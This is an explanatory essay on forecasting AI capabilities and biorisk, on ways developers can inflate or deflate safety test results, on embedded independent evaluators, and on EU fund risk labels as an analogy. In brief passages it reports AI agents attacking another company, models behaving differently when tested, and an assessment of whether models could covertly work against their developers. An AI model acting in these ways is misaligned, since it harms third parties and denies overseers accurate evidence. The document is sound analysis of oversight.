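*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median forecast was that no model would match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, o3 reached that level within months of the survey. The median expert had also estimated that a model this good would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. A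 government relying on the forecast would have prepared for that fivefold increase in the 2030s, although the experts' own estimates imply that it was due in 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and people with strong forecasting records. In late 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*.

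The apparent five-year error comes from a test of only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from about 12% to 62%, which just includes even the original 14% forecast. A reader's comment under the article says that the previous top four models had solved one problem each but three between them, so GPT-5.2 added two problems to what models could collectively do. The experts clearly underestimated the score, but their error about the pace of progress was probably smaller than a score more than twice their forecast suggests.

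People who follow AI closely did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzed predictions from 421 people, mostly readers of the publication AI Digest. Half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The group's median forecasts for the end of 2025 were nearly exact on RE-Bench (1.1 against an actual 1.13) and on FrontierMath as a whole (40% against 40.7%).

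The FrontierMath forecasts are less impressive than they look. The score jumped from 2% to 24% with o3 while the survey was still open, and most of the accuracy came from people who answered after seeing the news. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that the median forecast before the jump was for a score that o3 passed a year early.

The survey respondents' biggest miss on the benchmarks was Cybench, where they expected 62% and the best score was 82%. Pimpale and colleagues' higher forecast, 66%, was also too low. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents assumed the tasks were hard without extrapolating the trend, and that others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability. The second reason is specific to dangerous capabilities, since a forecaster has to predict both what a model can do and which results its developer will publish.

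### When they were too fast

Forecasters greatly overestimated how much language models would help novices in the 153-person laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with language models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% with language models and 6.6% with only the internet.

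Chance could explain the error for the internet-only group, because five successes among about 76 people are compatible with a true rate of 2% to 15%. The error for the group with language models is hard to attribute to chance, because four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, less than half of what forecasters expected. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with a median of 40% for novices with language models. The superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, expected 16%.

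In biology, forecasters expected models to take much longer than they did to match experts on a written test, and then expected models to help novices much more than they did. These errors run in opposite directions, so a regulator can't correct for them by shifting every forecast earlier or later. It needs to know whether a forecast is about a test or about what people can achieve with the model. Respondents who learned the result of the novice trial expect 7% of novices with language models to succeed if researchers repeat it in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues warn against using one noisy trial to draw firm conclusions about who forecasts best.

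*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027, also predicted faster progress than has occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, early 2026), a review by the scenario's creators, concluded that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, grew slightly faster than in the scenario.

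The 65% figure is an average that gives equal weight to each category of prediction. The mean over individual predictions is 75%, partly because 7 of the 15 concern computing power. Progress on time horizons was at 104% of the pace in the group's underlying model, but at 66% of the pace in a graph it had published that contained a mistake.

Progress slower than *AI 2027* projected does little by itself to refute the scenario. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's creators, says its timeline was close to the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they started writing, so Kokotajlo gave about even odds that events would be slower. Naam makes a more serious criticism. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and that *AI 2027* overestimated the length of such tasks by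 more than a hundredfold. The scenario's horizons refer to benchmark tasks, and its creators expected real work to be harder, but many readers would have taken the horizons as a guide to real work.

*AI 2027* had AI speeding up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026, and in early 2026 its creators thought the real speedup was behind schedule. METR later estimated the same figure, 1.9, for Anthropic's overall acceleration in October. thezvi considers this several months ahead of the scenario, and notes that forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because METR measured progress on benchmarks at one company and attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which makes AI's share a speedup of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Still, discounting the scenario by a third after its first report card would have produced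 too slow a forecast on this measure.

### Scoring probabilities

It is easier to compare forecasters when they give probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and what happened:

(*p* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a 20% forecast scores 0.64 and a 70% forecast scores 0.09. If it doesn't, the 20% forecast scores 0.04 and the 70% forecast scores 0.49. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

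Forecasters get their best expected score by giving their real opinion. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). Saying 100% would give a worse expected score of 0.30, because there would be a 30% chance of getting the worst possible score, 1.

The AI Digest survey included questions about OpenAI's own risk tiers, under the version of its framework from 2023. Respondents estimated the chance that each tier would rise by the end of 2025. The three that Epoch AI could resolve all rose:

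| Area of risk | Change | Median forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to High | 30% | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | 0.12 |

The average score is 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% to everything. The largest error was again on biology, where many respondents doubted that models could give meaningful help to non-experts. But respondents were forecasting OpenAI's decisions as well as what its models could do. OpenAI raised the biology tier as a precaution, so a respondent could have correctly predicted weak evidence of real help and still scored badly. A fourth question, about persuasion, has no score because OpenAI removed that category in April 2025.

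Forecasts from a 2022 tournament look worse. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI experts gave probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that models later achieved on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters gave 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Treating each result as an event that happened gives average Brier scores of 0.50 for the experts and 0.77 for the superforecasters.

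These Brier scores shouldn't be compared with 0.25, because the events are the scores that models actually reached, which nobody knew in advance. If each figure is the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's probability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, which gives an average Brier score of 1/3. Both groups did worse than that, but on only three questions. Superforecasters were the most accurate group on the laboratory trial and the less accurate one here, which may only mean that they were more skeptical about AI both times.

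#### Why a few forecasts prove little

Suppose events of some kind happen 60% of the time, and one forecaster always predicts 60% while another always predicts 80%. After five independent events, the overconfident forecaster will have the better Brier score about a third of the time. The chance falls to about one in eight after 20 events and one in twenty after 50. Identifying the better forecaster with much confidence would take dozens of resolved forecasts, and most of the records above have between three and five.

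Forecasts for different AI benchmarks are far from independent. A new training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and hacking at once, so a forecaster who happened to expect it would look skilled on every question. Forecasting five benchmarks in one year may be closer to one test of a forecaster's judgement than to five.

Scoring forecasts hardly works for rare disasters. The experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%. If no such epidemic happens this year, a 0.3% forecast scores 0.000009 and a 3% forecast scores 0.0009, a tiny difference even though the second forecast puts the danger ten times higher. A regulator would have to wait decades to find out which forecaster was right, so it can only check forecasters on more frequent events, such as benchmark scores or attempted attacks, and hope that their skill carries over to rare disasters.

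### Can anyone check the developers?

The forecasts discussed so far come from outsiders, whose errors are a poor guide to how well developers would forecast their own models. Developers' private information should help them predict dates, but their stake in the answer may distort their judgement. Only a record of developers' own forecasts could show which effect is larger, and very little such record exists.

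Perhaps the best example of a forecast that came true is OpenAI's warning about High biological capability, a month before it put ChatGPT agent in that tier. But OpenAI also made the decision that fulfilled the forecast, and it gave no probability, so the forecast can't be given a Brier score. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, predicted that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rates this mostly false but hard to judge, because models' abilities are so uneven. Counting the prediction as false, its Brier score would be 0.26 if "probably" meant 51% and 0.81 if it meant 90%.

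Other projections by developers are even harder to check. Google thought only that a revised Gemini "might" reach its critical cyber level, which is consistent with the model reaching that level or not. Neither Pachocki's perplexity forecast nor Anthropic's expected doubling of research speed included a date.

Developers have the data to be more precise. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The odds of success (successes per failure) went from about 0.30 to 0.85. If the odds grew at the same rate for another seven months, the success rate would reach about 71% in May 2027. OpenAI could publish its own forecast for that month, with a probability attached, and everyone could compare it with the result, provided that OpenAI still measured success the same way.

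## How test results and projections can be manipulated

A developer that tests its own models usually benefits from a high score on a coding benchmark that customers read, because it helps sell the model, and from a low score on a test that can trigger safeguards, because avoiding them saves time and money. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, said in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* in December 2024 that without hard constraints "it is easy to do motivated reasoning" and cut safety work a little short to keep up with competitors.

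Developers have reasons to want both high and low scores on some tests. A high score on hacking tasks attracts customers who want to find weaknesses in their own software, but it also moves the model toward a higher cyber tier. A developer that advertises such a score can't easily claim that its model is bad at hacking. But it could use its best harness for the advertisement and a basic one for the safety test, so outsiders should compare the two.

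### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data. If a model has memorized a share *m* of the answers and can solve a share *s* of the remaining tasks, its score is *m* + (1 − *m*)*s*. A model that can solve 40% of the tasks without memorization would score 52% if it had memorized 20% of the answers, enough to pass a 50% cutoff.

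When a model has memorized the answers to a safety test, its inflated score puts it in too high a tier, which is less dangerous than putting it in too low a tier. But a developer can also use memorization as an excuse to dismiss a high score. The honest response is to test again with new questions, as OpenAI did when it suspected that GPT-6 Astra had seen the answers to ExploitBench.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs that OpenAI selected in 2024 with the help of expert engineers. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required a function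 name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for fixes to bugs that the description left out.

Those 82 problems are about 16% of the set. If the other problems are sound, a model with no memory of the answers would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 87%, which a model could therefore hardly reach without some memory of the answers.

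OpenAI found that models had memorized information about some of the benchmark's tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added the option that the hidden tests required. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem, over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. This doesn't show that anyone cheated, since the bugs and their fixes come from public code that many developers use for training. It also doesn't show how many points each model gained from memorization.

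The usual remedy is a private test set, whose questions the developer is meant never to see. But questions leak through use. A developer that runs its own model on the voting website Chatbot Arena receives every question that users ask that model. A developer can also train for a kind of test without having the questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that raising the share of Arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70% lifted the win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

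Private questions are also harder for outsiders to check. After abandoning SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which had fewer signs of contamination. In a later audit, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too. If the questions had been secret, outsiders would have had to trust whoever wrote them.

### Reporting the best of many attempts

A developer can also produce a misleading score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies do this in private. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in 2025.

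To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is well within the margin of error, which is about 20 points either way for each score. A company that can choose which score to publish can therefore benefit from chance. With that margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard and had complained to the organizers, but readers can check this calculation themselves.

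A developer that wants a lower risk tier would report its model's lowest score on a safety test. Suppose a model can solve 55% of all tasks of a given kind, the cutoff is 50%, and each test has 40 tasks. The model has about a 21% chance of scoring below the cutoff on one test. If the developer runs five tests with different tasks and reports only the lowest score, that score would be genuine, but the chance that it falls below the cutoff would be about 70%.

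Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish every score permanently and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. Such rules work when an outsider runs the test, but not when a company tests its own models and nobody else knows how many runs there were. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it noted that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a survey on the use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had shared only some of this evidence with METR. A developer could make it harder to pick a favorable result by telling an outsider beforehand which run will count, though it could still do unofficial runs first.

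### Weak elicitation and convenient tests

Weak elicitation is probably the easiest way to get a low score, because it only requires doing less work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on SWE-bench Verified showed that a simple harness can halve a model's score. A developer that wanted a low score could stop improving its harness once the result fell below the cutoff, and would look the same as one that had run out of time. Weak elicitation also happens without any plan to deceive. Anthropic has admitted that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic techniques.

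The choice of test matters as much as the effort put into it. A developer would pick tasks its model does well for advertising, but tasks that are too hard or have little to do with the danger for a safety test. It could also run a trial too small to reliably detect an effect. With 20 novices in each group, a trial would fail to detect a rise in the success rate from 10% to 30% more often than not, and the developer could then truthfully report "no statistically significant uplift". Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

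Developers could be required to publish how much labor and computing they put into each safety test, and to use a harness at least as good as the one they used for their advertised scores. An outside evaluator could then try to get a higher score from the same model. A much higher score would show that the developer's elicitation was weak. Without one, the model might still be more capable than the tests showed, since the developer and the evaluator could have missed the same technique.

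### Projections that suit the forecaster

A developer can distort a projection without hiding any test results. In the earlier example, a developer whose best model had a two-hour time horizon could honestly expect to reach an eight-hour tier in anywhere from 2 to 30 months. If the tier brings expensive duties, the developer can choose assumptions that lead to 30 months. If it wants to impress investors, or persuade legislators that only a few well-funded companies should build such models, it can choose assumptions that lead to 2 months. Either projection would survive an expert's review. The developer could also give the entire range, which is hard to prove wrong.

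The natural remedy is for the developer to give an outsider a dated forecast, with a probability or a range, which the outsider later compares with what happened. The outsider can score the forecast with a rule that penalizes vagueness. A standard rule for 90% ranges adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. If the developer reaches the tier after 10 months, a forecast of 6 to 12 months scores 6, while one of 2 to 30 months scores 28. If it takes 15 months, the narrow forecast scores 66 and the wide one still scores 28. So a developer can expect its best score by giving a range that reflects its real uncertainty.

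Judging a developer by its forecasting record is slow, because it takes dozens of forecasts to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. The developer would also have to register every forecast, or it could reveal only the successful ones. The developer also partly controls the outcome, since it could make a forecast of a low score come true through weak elicitation. Somebody else should therefore run the test used to check the forecast.

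A wrong forecast is weak evidence that the forecaster was dishonest. The virologists who badly overestimated how much language models would help novices had no model to sell. If a developer's errors were honest and equally likely in either direction, five in a row would all favor the company about 3% of the time, and ten in a row about 0.1% of the time. Even ten in a row could result from sincere optimism of the sort Hobbhahn described.

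### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that the model's hacking abilities made it too dangerous for general release. Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* recounts the company's claim that the model could knock out software that power plants, banks and armed forces rely on. Anthropic also started Project Glasswing, through which companies including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase would patch weaknesses the model had found in important software.

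Some people doubted that Anthropic's model was as dangerous as the company claimed, and there are obvious reasons for suspicion. Calling a product too powerful to sell also advertises it, and the claim supports the kind of regulation that Anthropic favors. The public couldn't test the model because Anthropic hadn't released it.

Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft the US government's AI Action Plan, took the claim seriously. He noted that Anthropic's partners seemed to believe it, and that the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary had called an urgent meeting of bank leaders about it. These reactions are weaker evidence than they seem, because under the rule for precautionary classification, a bank should join a cheap patching program even if it thinks an attack is unlikely, since a successful one would be so expensive. The officials may have called the meeting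 for the same reason.

Ball's better argument, for which he gives no figures, is that the model was about on trend for its size and computing power, and that people had forecast expert-level hacking for years. This makes the claim more believable without relying on Anthropic's honesty. Being on trend seems to conflict with Anthropic's description of a "significant leap", but both can be true, as the earlier example of a 20-step attack showed.

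By September, OpenAI had concluded that its own GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, so models with very dangerous hacking abilities did arrive within months, but this doesn't show that Mythos Preview already had them in April. Anthropic has since released other Mythos models, which could mean that its safeguards improved or that it had overstated the original model's danger.

The most useful evidence in a dispute like this is the list of vulnerabilities, because the people who maintain the affected software can confirm each one and judge its severity. A long list of serious vulnerabilities would show that the model could find them, but someone would have to test it against realistic defenses to show that it could shut down a power plant.

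### When misreporting pays

Suppose a model belongs in a higher tier, where safeguards and delay would cost its developer $50 million. The developer could instead report a result that keeps the model in the lower tier. If misreporting has a 10% chance of being detected and the penalty is $200 million, the expected penalty is $20 million (0.1 × $200 million), so misreporting would save the developer $30 million on average.

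In general, the expected penalty exceeds the savings only if

*q* × *F* > *C*, or equivalently *q* > *C*/*F*

where *q* is the chance of detection, *F* is the penalty and *C* is the cost of the higher tier. Here detection would have to be more than 25% likely (50/200). With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million. If a developer that gets caught must pay for the safeguards as well, honesty becomes the cheaper choice at a detection chance of 20% (50/250).

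The cost of delay could easily be the largest factor in this calculation. If being placed in the higher tier would cost a developer $500 million because a competitor would release its model first, a $200 million penalty would not deter the developer even if detection were certain. The laws themselves therefore need to set penalties that grow with what a company could gain.

The calculation leaves out reputation, lawsuits and the consciences of the people involved, all of which favor honesty. It also assumes that the developer knows it is misreporting, and a penalty does little to deter a company that has convinced itself its model is safe. Outside evaluators can help whether or not the misreporting is deliberate, because they raise the chance of detection and don't share the company's reasons for wanting a particular result.

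### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator that can only use the public version of a model can't tell how many tests the developer ran, what was in the training data, or whether the developer's engineers have a better harness. Someone with access to the company's internal systems could find out. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance for audits. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the second uses more private information and relies less on the company's statements. The top two are not yet feasible, and only the highest could rule out significant deception by the company.

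In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same at his company and give the evaluators "employee-like access". That month, both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to outside auditors or evaluators.

Negotiations over the details soon became difficult. According to The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were worried about trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

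Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may criticize those redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

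OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. The arrangements at the two companies differ a great deal:

| Company and evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
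| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can interview |
| OpenAI: METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a second assessment is not yet agreed |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
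| OpenAI: Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics said OpenAI's program fell well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees at all. OpenAI answered that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, though the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.

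thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That question has become more pressing. California's attorney general sued the company in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's assessments, as announced, also concentrate on alignment and safeguards. They will say little about whether a model belongs in the High or Critical tier for biology or cybersecurity. SecureBio's review for Anthropic comes closest to that question, but SecureBio has the weaker publication rights.

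A company that chooses and pays its evaluator has influence over it, even when the evaluator has good access. The first evaluator Anthropic chose, in September, was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund this work directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had published an open letter against such ties. Nonprofits that use their own money avoid this conflict of interest, but they are small.

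The team's small size is a serious limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, and contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his argument. According to Mother Jones, three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident. Six people could still make a difference if they chose what to inspect and the company couldn't predict their choice.

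### What employees can reveal

Employees know about discarded test results and abandoned forecasts that an evaluator may never think to ask for. Whistleblower protection would stop a company from punishing employees who report them. In the earlier example, a 15% chance that an evaluator detects a false report would not deter the developer. An independent 15% chance that an employee reveals it would raise the total chance of detection to about 28% (1 − 0.85<sup>2</sup>), just above the 25% needed.

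The two chances are not really independent, because evaluators learn a lot from employees. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. The public statements alone don't show who is right, and employees who are unsure may say nothing.

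Protection for employees who speak out is also hard to design, because companies have real secrets that an employee could leak by claiming a safety concern. thezvi describes one compromise in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but not whether it would have changed the model's tier.

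## Risk labels on investment funds

Regulators can stop a company from picking a convenient result by prescribing the whole calculation. The Committee of European Securities Regulators did this in 2010 for UCITS, the EU's standard type of investment fund for the general public. Its guidelines set out how to calculate the synthetic risk and reward indicator, a label that ranks funds from 1 (lowest risk) to 7. One of the committee's stated aims was to "leave no room for manipulation" (CESR, 2010).

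The label depends on volatility, which measures how widely a fund's returns vary around their average. The fund's manager takes the weekly returns of the last five years and calculates

volatility = √[ *m*/(*T* − 1) × Σ(*r*<sub>*t*</sub> − *r̄*)<sup>2</sup> ]

Here *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the return in week *t*, *r̄* is the average weekly return, *T* is the number of weeks (260) and *m* is the number of weeks in a year (52). A manager who has only monthly returns uses 60 for *T* and 12 for *m*. The result is the weekly standard deviation multiplied by √52, or about 7.2, which converts it to a yearly figure. The manager then looks up the class:

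| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility from | 0% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% |

A fund whose weekly returns have a standard deviation of 1.2% has an annual volatility of about 8.7%, which puts it in class 4. If the weekly standard deviation is 2.2%, the annual volatility is about 15.9% and the fund is in class 6.

A fund changes class only if its volatility has been outside the old class at every weekly or monthly reading for four months. If it has moved through several classes in that time, it gets the class that matches most of the readings. CESR wanted this rule to keep funds near a boundary from switching back and forth because of sampling error, which is fairly small here. If returns follow a normal distribution, a volatility of 8.7% can be estimated from 260 weekly returns to within about three-quarters of a percentage point, compared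 with 15 points for the earlier benchmark of 40 tasks. Real returns include more extreme weeks than a normal distribution does, so the true margin is wider.

### Why the label reacts late

Suppose the fund in class 4 suddenly becomes riskier, and its weekly standard deviation goes from 1.2% to 2.2% and stays there. Its true volatility is now 15.9%, but most of the returns in the calculation still come from the calmer period:

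| Time since the change | Calculated volatility | Class for that volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9.6% | 4 |
| 1 year | 10.5% | 5 |
| 2 years | 12.1% | 5 |
| 4 years | 14.7% | 5 |
| 5 years | 15.9% | 6 |

The calculated volatility passes 10% after about 37 weeks and 15% after about 221 weeks. Under the four-month rule, the label would change to 5 after about a year and to 6 after more than four and a half years.

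The formula responds faster to a crash. A single week with a 20% loss would raise the first fund's volatility from 8.7% to about 12.4%, well into class 5. But the label would not have to change for another four months, and investors would already have lost the money. That week would stay in the calculation for five years. When it dropped out, the fund would look safer even if nothing about it had changed.

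Some dangers don't show up in past returns. A fund might make small, steady gains but have a 1 in 500 chance each week of losing 30%. It would have a 59% chance of going five years without such a loss. If its ordinary returns had a standard deviation of 0.2% a week, it would be in class 2 for all that time. After the loss, its volatility would be about 13.5%, which is class 5.

CESR knew that past volatility could mislead, so it made exceptions for some funds. "Total return" funds, for example, can quickly move money between shares and bonds. CESR required their managers to use the highest of three figures: past volatility, the volatility of the current mix of assets, and the volatility implied by the fund's risk limit, if it has one. Managers who changed a fund's strategy also had to recalculate its class without waiting four months. So the label for some funds used either measured past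 volatility or an estimate of future risk, whichever was higher.

### A stable label that says little about the riskiest funds

Zalewska (2021), in *Are SRRI risk classes informative about pension funds' risk–return characteristics?*, applied the method to 518 British pension funds and 1,908 mutual funds, using data from 1990 to 2021. She found the classes relatively stable over time and roughly in line with what the funds owned. Money market funds were no higher than class 2, bond funds mostly in classes 3 and 4, and share funds typically in class 5 or above. The class is useful for a fund with mixed assets, but an investor who already knows that a fund holds only bonds learns little from seeing a 3 or a 4.

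The risk class did not help investors judge how risk related to return for funds in class 5 and above, which made up about two thirds of Zalewska's sample. She also worries that the evenly spaced class numbers encourage people to take too much risk, because moving from class 4 to class 5 looks like a small step but can mean switching from bonds to shares.

A stable label is useful only if the fund's risk is also stable. CESR chose the class boundaries as a compromise between spreading funds across the classes and keeping them from changing class too often. Many funds changed class at once in the market turmoil of the Covid-19 pandemic. FE fundinfo warned in *40% of UCITS share classes need to update KIIDs imminently* that up to 40% of UCITS funds would have to reissue their information documents, which carry the label. FE fundinfo provides data and technology to fund companies, so it had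 an interest in making the matter sound urgent. But even a much smaller share would mean that many investors saw the label on their fund change after prices had fallen. Most of the changes were presumably to a higher risk class, since volatility had just jumped.

### A better formula with the same five years

The EU has since replaced this label with the summary risk indicator, which also runs from 1 to 7. The indicator has applied to packaged retail and insurance-based investment products (PRIIPs) since 2018 and to UCITS funds since January 2023, according to SIX's *Going Beyond Regulation for Better Investor Protection*. For an ordinary fund, the manager estimates a loss that the fund should exceed only 2.5% of the time, allowing for lopsided returns and extreme events, and then converts it into an equivalent volatility.

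Herr, Clausse and Vrins (2021), in *Migration to the PRIIPs framework*, compared the old and new methods on 200 randomly chosen funds. The more sophisticated risk measure made little difference, changing the average fund's volatility by no more than 0.09 percentage points before the pandemic and by 0.56 points in 2020. Changes in how often managers sampled returns, and over how long a period, mattered more. The new formula can better reflect extreme events in a fund's history, but not those that have yet to happen.

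The new class boundaries had a large effect. They are at 0.5%, 5%, 12%, 20%, 30% and 80%, and Herr and colleagues found that most funds without extreme volatility were now crowded into classes 2 to 4. The UK has adopted a third scale, from 1 to 10. If the equivalent volatility is the same as the ordinary one, three funds would compare as follows:

| Volatility | 2010 EU label (1–7) | Later EU indicator (1–7) | New UK score (1–10) |
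|---|---|---|---|
| 8.7% | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 15.9% | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 25% | 7 | 5 | 8 |

A fund could therefore move from the highest class to the middle of the scale without becoming any safer. Comparing "High" at two AI companies is difficult for the same reason, but with funds, anyone can look up the boundaries and convert one label into another.

### Projections that repeated the last five years

The PRIIPs document also told investors how much money they might get back. Flynn reports in *European Commission proposes new 'stress scenario' for PRIIPs products* that the European Parliament rejected the first version of the rules because the projections could be over-optimistic. The Commission responded by adding a "stress" scenario, which covers extreme conditions, to the existing unfavorable, moderate and favorable scenarios.

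The three original scenarios came from a model of possible returns based on the previous five years. The unfavorable scenario was the 10th percentile, so the model gave a 10% chance of a worse result. The moderate scenario was the 50th percentile and the favorable one the 90th. In a simplified version of the calculation, an investment of 1 grows over *T* years to

exp(μ*T* + *z*σ√*T*)

Here exp is the exponential function, μ is the average yearly growth rate over the last five years, σ is the volatility, and *z* is −1.28, 0 or 1.28 for the three scenarios. With a volatility of 12%, €10,000 invested for five years would give these projections:

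| Growth over the last five years | Unfavorable | Moderate | Favorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | €11,700 | €16,500 | €23,300 |
| 2% a year | €7,800 | €11,100 | €15,600 |

After a strong five years, even the unfavorable scenario is a gain of 17%. Over long periods, the assumed growth outweighs the allowance for bad luck, because the growth increases in proportion to time while the allowance increases only with the square root of time.

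Five years of returns also give a much less precise estimate of growth than of volatility. With a volatility of 12%, the standard error of the average yearly growth rate is 12%/√5, or about 5.4 percentage points. A fund that grew by 10% a year could easily have an underlying rate from about zero to 20%. Using daily instead of weekly prices doesn't help, because the average depends only on the prices at the start and end of the period.

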